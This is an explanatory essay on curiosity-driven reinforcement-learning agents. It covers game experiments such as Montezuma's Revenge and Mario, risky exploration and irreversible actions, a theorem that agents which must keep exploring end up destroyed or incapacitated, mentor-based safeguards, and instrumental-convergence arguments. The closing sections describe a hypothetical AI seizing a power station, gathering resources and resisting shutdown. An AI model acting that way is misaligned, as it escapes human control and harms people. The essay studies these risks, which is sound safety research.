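In their study of 54 games and simulations, Burda and colleagues rewarded agents only for surprise, and the agents learned to avoid dying. Death carried no explicit penalty, but it sent an agent back to the beginning of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well, so it earned very little reward there. In Breakout, for example, running out of lives restores the full, regular wall of bricks, so the agent could see more surprising patterns only by keeping the ball in play.

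To rule out a simpler explanation than curiosity, Burda and colleagues removed the signal that programs usually receive when a game ends, so that losing the last life was like any other change on the screen for their agents. The signal can reveal what the designer wants. For example, a program that gets 1 point for every step it stays alive will score well in Breakout without any curiosity.

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. with no reward except curiosity. The agent got through more than 30 per cent of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies. The paper suggests that dying kept the agent in a small part of the game, where its curiosity would run out. Some of the agent's caution may also have come from the curiosity signal itself.

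The caution also depends on how people design games. New scenery usually lies further on, so an agent has to stay alive to reach it. If a game generated a random new map after every death, dying would be a good way to find something new. Curiosity did not always lead to good scores. The better of two versions of the curious agent outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, but in some, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse.

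### Jumping over skulls

Burda and colleagues reported nearly the reverse in their paper on random network distillation. Their agents received both a novelty bonus and the game's own points. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often settled into playing with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. In Pitfall!, another game, they behaved similarly.

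Their tentative explanation is that dangerous states are hard to reach, so they are rare in the agent's experience and may still earn a bonus when safer states no longer do. Under the 1/√n visit bonus, a corridor the agent has walked 10,000 times earns it 0.01, while a spot beside the skull that it has reached 100 times earns it 0.1. The agent therefore favors the spot beside the skull, where the bonus is ten times larger, although the formula takes no account of the danger.

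A record of one long game fits this explanation. Many of the spikes in the bonus came at eventful moments, including four lost lives and eight narrow escapes from an enemy.

If rarity is the whole explanation, the agent should eventually lose interest in the dance too. After another 9,900 visits, the spot beside the skull would give no larger a bonus than the corridor. But a failed jump cuts a visit short, so the spot may become familiar only slowly. The rescaling of bonuses described earlier may also keep the agent pursuing small differences between them.

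Alternatively, danger may have had little to do with this behaviour. The skull moves, the lasers switch on and off, and the bridges vanish, so these places offer more varied pictures than an empty corridor. An agent drawn to moving things would behave the same way. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to add harmless moving objects and deadly stationary ones. The paper reports the behaviour only as something the researchers noticed, and gives no count of how often agents did it or how often they died.

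The same curiosity drive can make an agent avoid death and still spend its time close to it. An agent jumping over a skull is in danger, but it is not trying to die, because death would cut it off from the unfamiliar place and might send it back to somewhere familiar.

An agent that runs out of novelty may stop exploring instead of turning to danger. After training on the first level, the Mario agent covered an average distance of 319 on the third. After further training on the third level with curiosity alone, the distance fell to 97.5. The agent could not get past one hard point and had already learned what came before that point, so it received almost no reward and its skills decayed. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* draws a loose analogy to boredom, in which the agent "gets bored and stops exploring".

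### What a game over costs

The risk an agent accepts depends on how its designer treats the end of a game. In an episodic treatment, the agent expects no reward after a game over, while in a non-episodic one, a game over is just another transition and the agent's expected reward includes the novelty it will find in later games.

Burda and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who is playing a video game and suspects there is a secret room, which she can reach only by a tricky manoeuvre that will probably end the game. If Alice were an episodic agent, a game over would reduce her future reward to exactly zero, which might make her too cautious. A human player would only have to play through the beginning again, which is dull but bearable.

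Suppose the secret room is worth 10 to Alice's curiosity, the manoeuvre works one time in five, and carrying on safely is worth 3. If a game over is worth nothing, the attempt is worth

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2

and she carries on safely. If she can start again, and starting again is worth 2, the attempt is worth

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

and she tries it. Satiation can change the first answer as well. Once the safe part of the game has become so familiar that it is worth only 1.5, even an Alice who expects nothing after a game over will attempt the manoeuvre.

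The experiments fit this reasoning. Among agents that received only the novelty bonus, the non-episodic ones found more rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and one run reached 21 of the 24 on the first level. When Burda and colleagues combined the novelty bonus with the game's points, they made only the bonus non-episodic. If points also carried over from one game to the next, an agent could endlessly collect an easy reward near the start and deliberately get a game over to collect it again.

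Curiosity could also lead an agent to end its game on purpose. Never Give Up renews its bonus for familiar rooms in each new episode. If its designer also treated a game over as one more transition, an agent that had seen everything in the current game would have a reason to end it and collect those bonuses again.

The sign of the reward also matters, because an episodic agent tries to keep the game going when rewards are positive and to end it as quickly as possible when they are negative. If a designer imitated human boredom by giving an agent a reward of −0.01 for each dull step, an endless dull game would be worth −1 at a discount factor of 0.99. Ending the game would be worth 0, so the agent would prefer to end it.

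### A one-way door

Suppose an agent lives in a familiar region that pays a novelty bonus of b per step. A door leads out of the region. Going through it pays 1, once, because it is new. After that, the agent can never return and never earns anything again. With γ = 0.99, the two choices are worth

staying: b + 0.99b + 0.99²b + … = 100b

leaving: 1

The agent stays while b, the region's reward per step, is above 0.01 and leaves once b falls below it. When b is 0.03, staying is worth 3, and the agent ignores the door. When b is 0.005, staying is worth only 0.5, and the agent gives up all future reward for a single new experience. Satiation alone triggers this irreversible action, since the door itself has not changed.

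This calculation treats b as constant, but an agent leaves at the same point even if it knows that b will keep falling. Waiting one more step earns it b but reduces the 1 from the door to 0.99, so waiting is worthwhile only while b is above 0.01.

The agent leaves the region sooner when its curiosity is satisfied faster. Suppose the region has 100 states, which the agent visits in turn. With a bonus of 1/√n, it leaves after about a million steps. With 1/n it leaves after about 10,000, and with 1/n² after about 1,000. A more patient agent stays longer because the threshold for leaving is 1 − γ, which is 0.001 when γ is 0.999. But all three bonuses eventually fall below any threshold above zero, so even a more patient agent eventually leaves.

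The threshold also depends on the reward behind the door. If the agent gets p per step there forever, leaving is worth 1 + 99p.

| Behind the door | Value of leaving | The agent leaves once b falls below |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.01 |
| The start of the game, paying 0.05 a step | 5.95 | 0.06 |
| Endless coin tosses, paying 0.25 a step | 25.75 | 0.26 |
| A rich new region, paying 0.5 a step | 50.5 | 0.51 |

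If the door leads to a restart, the agent behaves much like the Breakout players. It avoids the door while its present surroundings are much more interesting than the start of the game. Once the reward from those surroundings falls below about 0.06 a step, the agent prefers to restart. If the start is just as interesting as where it already is, the agent will use the door whenever b is below 1, because it gives up only one step of familiar reward. After many restarts, the door also becomes familiar and stops attracting the agent.

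A rich new region attracts even an agent that is barely bored. Leaving for it is irreversible but, like emigrating, not necessarily harmful. An agent chooses a door with nothing behind it only when it is almost completely satiated. So in this example, satiation matters most for the doors that are worst for the agent.

The example makes the exit more likely than it might be in practice, because the agent has no other reason to stay. Any lasting reward above 0.01 a step, such as a small, steady task reward, would keep it in the region for good. The agents that played with skulls had already collected the points they could reliably get, so they had little task reward left to keep them away from the skulls.

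Before trying the door, the agent must also expect a reward of 1 for going through it. Many programs learn a state's reward only by reaching that state, but some assume in advance that unknown things are good. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes one such method, R-MAX, which gives a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to any action whose results it does not know well. Once the program knows its own region well, actions there earn no bonus, while going through the untried door still carries the maximum bonus.

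### Worlds that restart

Most experiments on curious agents take place in games that restart when the agent loses. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an agent that loses an Atari game "just gets transported back to the starting state", so it has little incentive to be careful. A robot that drives off a cliff may not survive to learn from it. People avoid many fatal mistakes because of reflexes and upbringing, whereas the algorithms Leike describes learn that a state is bad only by visiting it.

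Moldovan and Abbeel make a similar complaint about novelty bonuses in particular. A program can explore by heading for rarely visited states if it can get back from all of them, but most physical systems would break before such a program had explored much. A person learning to fly a model helicopter lifts it slightly off the ground, puts it straight down again, and stays low enough to land safely by switching it off. A bonus for unfamiliar states gives a program no reason to do the same. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) remarks that much of the field avoids this problem by studying only worlds in which agents can recover from their mistakes.

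Restarts also distort risk calculations. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical delivery robot that earns 100 points for a delivery, minus 1 for each time step. A safe route takes 20 steps and earns 80 points. A direct route through a crowd takes 10 steps and earns 90, but each trip carries a 1 per cent chance that someone destroys the robot. The direct route therefore averages about 89 points a trip, and if the designer replaces the robot after each accident, it remains the better route however many trips are made.

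A single robot can't replace itself. It has a 63 per cent chance of being destroyed within 100 trips through the crowd, and if it always goes that way it can expect to earn only 8,910 points in total. The safe route has the higher average total from the 23rd trip onwards. This robot has no novelty bonus, but a designer who judges curious agents by their average over thousands of restarted games could make the same mistake and choose one that would destroy itself early in a world without restarts.

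Recent methods rely on restarts in other ways. *Adventurer* (2025) counters the fading bonus by storing the most novel states the agent has found and starting later episodes from them. This assumes that the agent can easily return to any state. In the theory behind *SUN* (2026), another novelty-seeking method, the agent also returns to its starting state after each episode. *SUN* cites a proof that learning to reach many goals can be exponentially harder without these resets.

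Restarts also help agents that are only stuck. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) compared agents that ran without interruption with agents that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a restart at each step. The agents with restarts generally learned much better. In one task, where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, an uninterrupted agent seemed to spend a long time stuck in a small range of positions. An agent that seems to explore a game well may owe part of its success to restarts.

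However, restartable games can also exaggerate how readily an agent seeks danger. An agent that fails to jump over a skull loses only a life in a game that can be restarted. If it expected a mistake to end all its future rewards, it might keep away, as Alice did in the episodic calculation. So the skull observation doesn't show that curious agents would take the same risk if death were final.

### Experiments with irreversible actions

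Very few experiments have measured irreversible actions by agents with a novelty bonus. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) comes closest, by counting deaths. Its agents explored a grid with deadly lava and patches of ice that could make them slip in a random direction. They could reach the largest area by a shortcut over the ice or by a longer, more reliable path. Each agent had 10,000 steps, and the researchers ran each version five times.

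The agent that sought information gain explored most thoroughly, but it often risked dying because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava. Another agent sought empowerment, which measures how much control its actions give it over what happens next. It stayed where it started and never died. An agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death than the agent that sought information gain alone.

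The information-seeking agent's deaths are evidence against the idea that boredom is the main source of danger. The agent went onto the ice because it was still curious about it, and it would probably have died less often if its interest in slipping had faded sooner. Mantiuk and colleagues found that, contrary to theory, information gain often failed to distinguish what the agent could still learn from what was random.

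Death was also temporary in this experiment. It ended the episode, and the agent could start another with what it had learned. The experiment compared different kinds of curiosity, but did not compare the same agent before and after its curiosity faded.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, studied lasting damage more directly, but they didn't isolate the effect of curiosity. In one of their simulations, an agent has to get past a trap that pulls harder than the agent can push. The researchers enlarged the trap in stages, always leaving a safe path to the goal, and measured how often agents that had learned without restarts ended a test run permanently stuck.

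| Size of the trap (0 = none, 1 = largest) | Test runs that ended in the trap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 per cent |
| 0.25 | 63 per cent |
| 0.5 | 85 per cent |
| 1 | 93 per cent |

Agents that had learned with restarts did not get stuck. No agent got stuck when the researchers kept the trap the same size but weakened its pull enough to allow escape, which is good evidence that irreversibility caused the failures, rather than the difficulty of steering around a large obstacle. A simulated robot arm pushing objects near the edge of a table showed the same pattern. As the goals moved closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10 to 95 per cent.

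One of the compared methods, R3L, uses a novelty bonus. According to *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduced it, R3L alternates between practising the task and disturbing its surroundings, and learns how to disturb them using random network distillation. With the largest trap, R3L got stuck in nearly every run. But so did an ordinary agent that learned without restarts, so the result is weak evidence on whether the bonus made things worse.

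Another method, MoReFree, plans with a learned model of its world. It fell into the trap while exploring, but eventually learned to cross at high speed without getting caught. A single real robot that fell in on its first attempt would not have had the chance to learn this.

Agents also make irreversible choices inside games that restart. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has six doors and four keys, and each key works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so a player has to leave two easier doors shut to save keys for it. Burda and colleagues found that their agents rarely did this. Opening the easy doors earned points at once, and the novelty bonus gave too little incentive to wait. The agents used up keys they could not replace at least as much because of the points as because of curiosity.

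Viteri and colleagues prove that in their alarm machine, agents rewarded for empowerment permanently give up the answer, just as agents rewarded for surprise do. This follows from the rewards alone, however well the agent plans. But the agent chooses at the start, before anything has become familiar, so satiation plays no part in the choice.

Other recent work does not address the question. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gives its agents a need for novelty that they can satisfy, but resets both the need and the world after every episode.

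There is therefore very little direct evidence. None of these experiments gave an agent both a fading bonus and a permanent exit and recorded whether it became more likely to leave as the bonus fell. A suitable test would put two groups of agents in the same room with the same one-way door, let the bonus for the room fade in one group, and hold it constant in the other. A third group could have a door that opens from both sides, to check whether agents treat a permanent exit differently from an ordinary one.

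## Why an agent that must keep exploring ends up destroyed or incapacitated

The agent at the one-way door left because its surroundings had become dull. An ideal learner can reach the same end by refusing to rule anything out. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter, proves that, under one assumption about the world an agent is in, any agent certain to learn how to act well in every possible world will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem covers agents that explore less and less as they learn.

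### What it means to learn any world

The agent's world never restarts and may contain traps. At the start, the agent knows only that this world follows some rule a computer could calculate, possibly one involving chance.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two standards for learning in such worlds. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent gets arbitrarily close to perfect play and stays there, whichever world it is in. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent does so only on average, so it can keep making serious mistakes forever if they take up a share of its time that shrinks toward zero. For example, if one lever pays out two times in three and another one time in three, weak optimality allows an agent to pull the worse lever at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, which strong optimality rules out.

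Both standards compare the agent's expected future reward with the best that is possible from its present position. An agent that falls into an inescapable trap therefore passes, because no agent could do better from inside the trap. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discounted total is scaled so that a reward of 1 at every future step has a value of 1. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, point out that even an agent that destroys itself on its first step, and earns 0 from then on, counts as optimal.

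The theorem's one assumption, "No Heaven", is that the agent's value never approaches 1, so the agent cannot get nearly maximal reward forever. It can still get a reward of 1 infinitely often. For example, if rewards alternate between 1 and 0, a patient agent's value stays near 0.5. The assumption matters because an agent already in heaven would have nothing to gain by trying anything else.

### Why the agent must try everything

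Suppose an agent keeps passing a red lever. It has pulled the lever three times without result and never pulls it again. The agent gets a value of 0.6 from its other activities.

A second world is identical except that the fourth pull brings a reward of 1 at every step forever. The agent never makes a fourth pull, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way. But each time it stands at the lever in the second world, the best possible value is 1 and the agent's is 0.6. That gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal there. A computer could also calculate the second world's rule, so the agent fails a standard that covers all computable worlds.

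The argument also works for an agent that gives up after three million pulls, and for longer plans. If the agent keeps starting a ten-step plan but always stops before the last step, there is a possible world in which that step leads to heaven. The result is the paper's Try Everything Lemma: if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring, the agent will try every computable plan in it, for any finite number of steps, infinitely often.

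This holds even if the agent puts the chance of heaven at one in a trillion, because it has to do well in every computable world, including the improbable ones.

The theorem follows quickly. Suppose some plan has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, and the chance to use it keeps coming up. The agent's probability of surviving n separate attempts is at most

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

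If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying or incapacitating the agent, its probability of surviving is about 37 per cent after 1,000 attempts and 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. Since the number of attempts has no limit, the probability of surviving for ever is zero.

The proof does not depend on what the event is. If the agent keeps having a chance to burn down a forest, it will eventually do so, even if it has no liking for fires. The same holds for harmless events, such as stacking ten stones.

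### What "incapacitated" covers

An event can fail to happen only if it becomes inaccessible, meaning that no recurring situation gives the agent even a small fixed chance of causing it. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the paper calls this incapacitation. It compares the agent to a patient in a mental hospital, where even a pen could be used for self-destruction. On this view, an agent with no way to destroy itself would have lost much of its power to act.

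"Incapacitated" may be too negative a word for some cases. Suppose an agent improves its defences after every dangerous attempt. Its most lethal plan has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it the first time, a quarter of that the second time, a ninth of that initial chance the third time, and so on. The agent then has a 98 per cent chance of surviving for ever. Because the chance of destruction falls towards zero with each attempt, destruction counts as inaccessible. The agent is therefore incapacitated under the theorem, although most people would call it robust. However, its defences would have to withstand every plan it could follow, including plans to sabotage them.

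The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, which are certain to cause an event only if opportunities to cause it make up a lasting share of their time. An opportunity at every hundredth step is enough, but opportunities at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are not.

### Exploration that fades but never ends

This danger also applies to agents whose curiosity fades. Two of the agents the theorem covers, BayesExp and Inq, explore for information gain, and they explore less and less because their starting beliefs leave them only a finite amount to learn.

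BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter designed and Leike later revised, compares the information it expects to gain from exploring with a threshold. If the expected information exceeds the threshold, it explores for roughly as many steps as it looks ahead. Otherwise, it takes one step towards reward and checks again. It explores less often as it learns, but the threshold also falls towards zero, so an experiment it passed over earlier can later exceed the threshold.

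Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, explores with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to a cap. It considers "expeditions" of every length, but decides again at each step whether to continue. For a three-step expedition, the cap is 1 in 36 per step, so Inq has at most a 1 in 46,656 chance of completing one by these decisions. If Inq instead committed itself to long expeditions, its performance would collapse each time it started one. Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq's total probability of exploring falls to zero.

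An agent's probability of exploring can approach zero without exploration ever ending. The paper's example is an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t. The table compares this agent with one that explores with probability 1/t², assuming that one exploration in ten is fatal.

| | Probability 1/t | Probability 1/t² |
|---|---|---|
| Expected explorations in a million steps | 14.4 | 1.64 |
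| Expected explorations in a trillion steps | 28.2 | 1.64 |
| Chance of surviving a million steps | 24 per cent | 84 per cent |
| Chance of surviving a trillion steps | 6 per cent | 84 per cent |

(The expected numbers ignore the possibility that the agent dies first.)

The 1/t agent never stops exploring for good, so its chance of survival keeps falling towards zero. This happens even though, by the millionth step, it explores only about once in a million steps, and an observer would probably think its curiosity was satisfied. The 1/t² agent does eventually stop, which gives it a good chance of surviving forever. But it might stop pulling the red lever when one more pull would have led to heaven, so it cannot be asymptotically optimal.

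If each exploration carries a fixed risk, the agent must therefore eventually stop exploring, rather than just explore less and less often, to be safe in the long run.

The theorem also covers an agent with no curiosity drive, such as one that uses Thompson sampling. This agent picks a possible world at random, in proportion to how probable it thinks each world is, and acts for a while as if that world were real. It then updates its beliefs and picks again. Now and then it will pick a world in which the red lever leads to heaven, and pull the lever. An agent that keeps testing possibilities it cannot rule out is therefore in danger even if it does not want novelty.

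### A Bayesian agent that stops

An agent that only maximises its expected reward may stop exploring for good. The best-known example is AIXI, Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent. It considers every computable world, gives simpler ones more weight, and revises these weights by the rules of probability as evidence comes in.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* works through a small example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The safe action always pays 0.5. The agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the uncertain action always pays 0. Otherwise, the uncertain action pays 1 from some step onwards, with a 25 per cent chance that it does so from the start. If the agent ever gets a 1, it can keep collecting 1 for ever.

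If the agent never tests the uncertain action, its value is 0.5. If it tests once at the start and then goes back to the safe action unless the test succeeds, its value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

The first term is the chance of immediate success. The second covers the case where the agent earns nothing for one step and 0.5 per step afterwards. The expected gain from the test is greater than the reward the agent gives up to run it.

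Now suppose the agent tests the action at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every world in which the action had begun to pay by then, and the chance that it will ever pay drops to 1 in 103. Even if the agent optimistically assumes that the next test would succeed in all the remaining paying worlds, another test is worth at most

1/103 × 1 + 102/103 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.455

This is less than the 0.5 it can have safely, so it never tests the action again.

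With a discount factor of 0.9, a failed test at step 9 would have been enough to rule out further tests. For a more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.999, this calculation rules them out only after a failure at about step 1,000. The more patient an agent is, the less it gives up by testing relative to the possible gain, so it may take risks for longer.

This agent stops exploring, as the hope for satiable curiosity requires. It stops while still slightly uncertain, because the possible gain no longer justifies what it would lose by exploring. If the uncertain action began to give reward at step 5,000, the agent might never find out, and it would keep getting half the reward it could. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing a great deal, but he never tried it.

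Stopping exploration does not guarantee safety either. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that AIXI's starting beliefs determine whether it avoids traps or steers into them. An agent that starts out strongly confident that heaven lies at the bottom of a cliff might destroy itself the first time it tests that belief.

### Agents that want only information

BayesExp and Inq take their exploration method from the computer scientist Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which have no task reward. One version, the entropy-seeking agent, looks for observations that are hard to predict, and another, the information-seeking agent, maximises information gain. Leike explains that the two behave identically in worlds without chance. In worlds with chance, the entropy-seeking agent has the noisy TV problem, according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction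 and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015).

The information-seeking agent does not have this problem. It learns both what its usual actions lead to and what would happen if it acted differently, whereas a reward-seeking agent may learn only about its usual actions.

The agent has no interest besides learning, so death matters to it only because it could learn nothing afterward. If a fatal experiment would teach it something just before it died, an agent that planned ahead without discounting the future would do the safe experiments first and save the fatal one for last. A strict limit on the total information it can gain would not stop it from running the fatal experiment, because it becomes willing to die when it has almost reached that limit.

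### Leaving exploration to a mentor

The paper that contains the theorem also proposes a less dangerous design, called Mentee. When Mentee is not exploring, it takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. To explore, it hands control to a mentor, who might be a person or a trusted program. The probability of a handover depends on how much Mentee expects to learn about the world and about how the mentor behaves.

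If Mentee does not become ever more far-sighted, its probability of handing over control is guaranteed to fall to zero, and in the long run it is guaranteed to get at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position. It may get more, since it can combine what it has seen in ways the mentor never tried. Like Inq, it may keep exploring forever at a falling rate. But it explores only things the mentor does, so if the mentor never pulls the red lever, Mentee won't pull it as an experiment.

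Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid in which each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and it handed only 6.7 per cent of its steps to the mentor. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Inq did so because it always had a reason to visit new squares. That habit partly explained its results in earlier tests on grids without traps, where it matched Thompson sampling on a small grid and beat it on a larger one.

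Mentee depends on a mentor who can be trusted not to cause the harm in question. A surgical robot would need a surgeon, and a flying robot would need a pilot. The mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger, since people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions because they would never think of them. When Mentee chooses its own actions to pursue reward, rather than to explore, it might still misjudge an unfamiliar situation and destroy itself.

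### Later work on asking for help

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the problem to a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. However capable it is, the agent can't guarantee the right choice on its own, but it could if it asked one question of someone who knows.

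They also object to asymptotic optimality because an agent permanently stuck in a terrible state can still meet that standard. They instead compare their agent with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so falling into a trap counts against the agent permanently. Their agent asks for help in situations unlike those it has seen. They prove that its average shortfall relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks questions both fall to zero, assuming that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

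The shortfall may shrink very slowly. If situations differ along n dimensions, the bound on the average shortfall after T steps shrinks roughly as T to the power −1/(2n + 2). After a million steps, the bound is about 3 per cent of its initial size with one dimension, but still about 53 per cent with ten.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act and receive a safe reward of 0. Declining in unfamiliar situations can work, but the agent has no safe way to explore if every situation is far from anything it has met. An agent that always headed for the least familiar place would keep putting itself in such situations.

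Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent treats novelty as a warning. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it also believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Suppose L is 1,000 and a new situation has a 1 per cent chance of bringing −1,000 for ever. The agent's value is then at most

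0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01

and it hands over control. It would do so for any such chance above about 0.2 per cent.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the agent's own choices never cause any simply describable event before a mentor has caused it. The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor. It learns this by starting periods of mentor control at random, which take up a share of its time that shrinks toward zero. This share shrinks so slowly that, with the settings in their proof and a discount factor of 0.99, mentors would still choose about 70 per cent of the actions around the millionth step.

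The agent also avoids good novelty. If no mentor can achieve a simply describable result, the agent can't be the first to achieve it through its own choices. It might also build an unrestricted successor that a mentor might be unable to stop.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem gives no estimate of how soon an agent will come to harm. A designer could make Inq follow a harmless routine for its first trillion steps and explore only afterwards. Inq would still be asymptotically optimal, because asymptotic optimality doesn't depend on any finite number of initial steps. The theorem would therefore still apply, but Inq's dangerous experiments might come long after anyone had stopped using it.

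The theorem also does not directly cover any program that could run on a computer. Cohen and colleagues state that no computable agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds, and Inq is not computable. Lattimore and Hutter show why for programs that make no random choices. For any such program, there is a computable world that calculates what the program will do next, gives a reward of 0 for that action and gives 1 for any other. The program always gets 0, when it could have received 1 at every step.

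A real program might still have to do well in some narrower range of worlds. The proof would apply if, for every action the program might give up trying, that range included a world where one more attempt led to heaven. Most curious programs don't have to meet such a requirement. A program whose novelty bonus has faded may ignore the red lever forever, so the theorem does not predict that it will destroy itself. But it may already have pulled a fatal lever while the bonus was still high.

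## Satiable curiosity and the acquisition of resources

A curious agent has to stay in operation, and it needs energy, instruments and somewhere to work. So it might do something drastic that isn't novel to it, such as taking over a power station, because the electricity will help it find new things later.

### Why most goals favour having more

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI with harmless goals may still do harm. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to share certain tendencies, such as improving themselves, unless their designers counteract them. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form, the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve something else, as most people pursue money. Bostrom thinks a few such goals would help with almost any final goal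 in almost any situation, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

The argument applies easily to curiosity. An agent that wants to see every species of beetle will see no more of them if someone switches it off, and will see them sooner if it has more cameras.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests a felt urge. He points out that filling in a tax return helps people with many goals, yet hardly anyone has a drive to do it. The distinction matters here because satiation weakens a drive or the reward it gives, not the usefulness of a resource. A person who tires of one film after another still wants the salary that pays for the tickets, since they never wanted the salary for its novelty. Likewise, an agent stays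 interested in electricity as long as it has a use for it.

The argument assumes that the agent's goal extends into the future, that more resources would improve its chances of achieving that goal, and that the agent realises this. It also assumes that the resources are worth more to the agent than what it gives up to get them, and that getting them does not damage something else it cares about. Bostrom accepts that the agent would sometimes have to give up too much, for example when rivals have already taken everything within reach. But he expects that a superintelligence without rivals would have to give up very little, because it could launch a single space probe that builds copies of itself.

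Greater intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses either. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which defends the argument, adds knowledge of the environment to the list of instrumental goals. If that is right, an agent whose curiosity drive was fully satisfied would still investigate whatever might be useful. Bostrom notes, however, that an agent gains nothing from information that could never change its decisions, unless it values knowledge for its own sake.

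Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of the argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define the power of a position as, roughly, the average reward an agent could get from there across the many goals it might have. Suppose an agent must choose between two corridors and cares only about the room it ends up in. The left corridor leads to one room and the right to three. If the four rooms have different rewards, they can be ranked in 24 ways, and the best room is on the right in 18 of them. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best room on the right is worth 0.75 on average, and the room on the left 0.5.

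Shutdown resembles the left corridor, because it leads to a single state that never changes. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying in operation. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others. However, they show that the step that gives an agent the most power is not always the most likely to be best.

An agent that tires of each room prefers the right corridor more reliably than the agents in this example, which go left in the six cases where their favourite room is there. An agent whose only reward is a fading novelty bonus has no lasting favourite. If it can walk between the three rooms on the right, it prefers them to the single room on the left, whatever the rooms contain.

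### What the critics dispute

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that agents will therefore seize it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would pursue power hard enough to disempower humanity permanently, and he thinks the leading arguments don't. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar objection about survival. An agent acts on its whole set of goals, and staying in operation may help with one goal without helping with the whole set.

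Bostrom argued in 2014 that instrumental convergence makes catastrophe the default outcome of building a superintelligence. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested this by working out what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and that preserve its desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also found that the agent would lean towards keeping its options open, but doubted that disempowering people would help it do so, because it would have fewer others to interact with. Some readers have replied that Gallow's models contain no action that resembles gathering resources. If so, the models can't settle whether agents would gather resources.

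Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by counting possible rewards. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner's reasoning implies that most agents will enter it. If that seems absurd because the states in Dreamland are so similar, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want.

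Going into Dreamland isn't absurd for a novelty-seeking agent, because its reward depends on how many states count as different under its formula. It would go in if every sheep looked new to it, just as it might spend its existence turning tiles on a wall. If all the sheep looked the same, it would soon be bored there, and a far-sighted agent would stay out.

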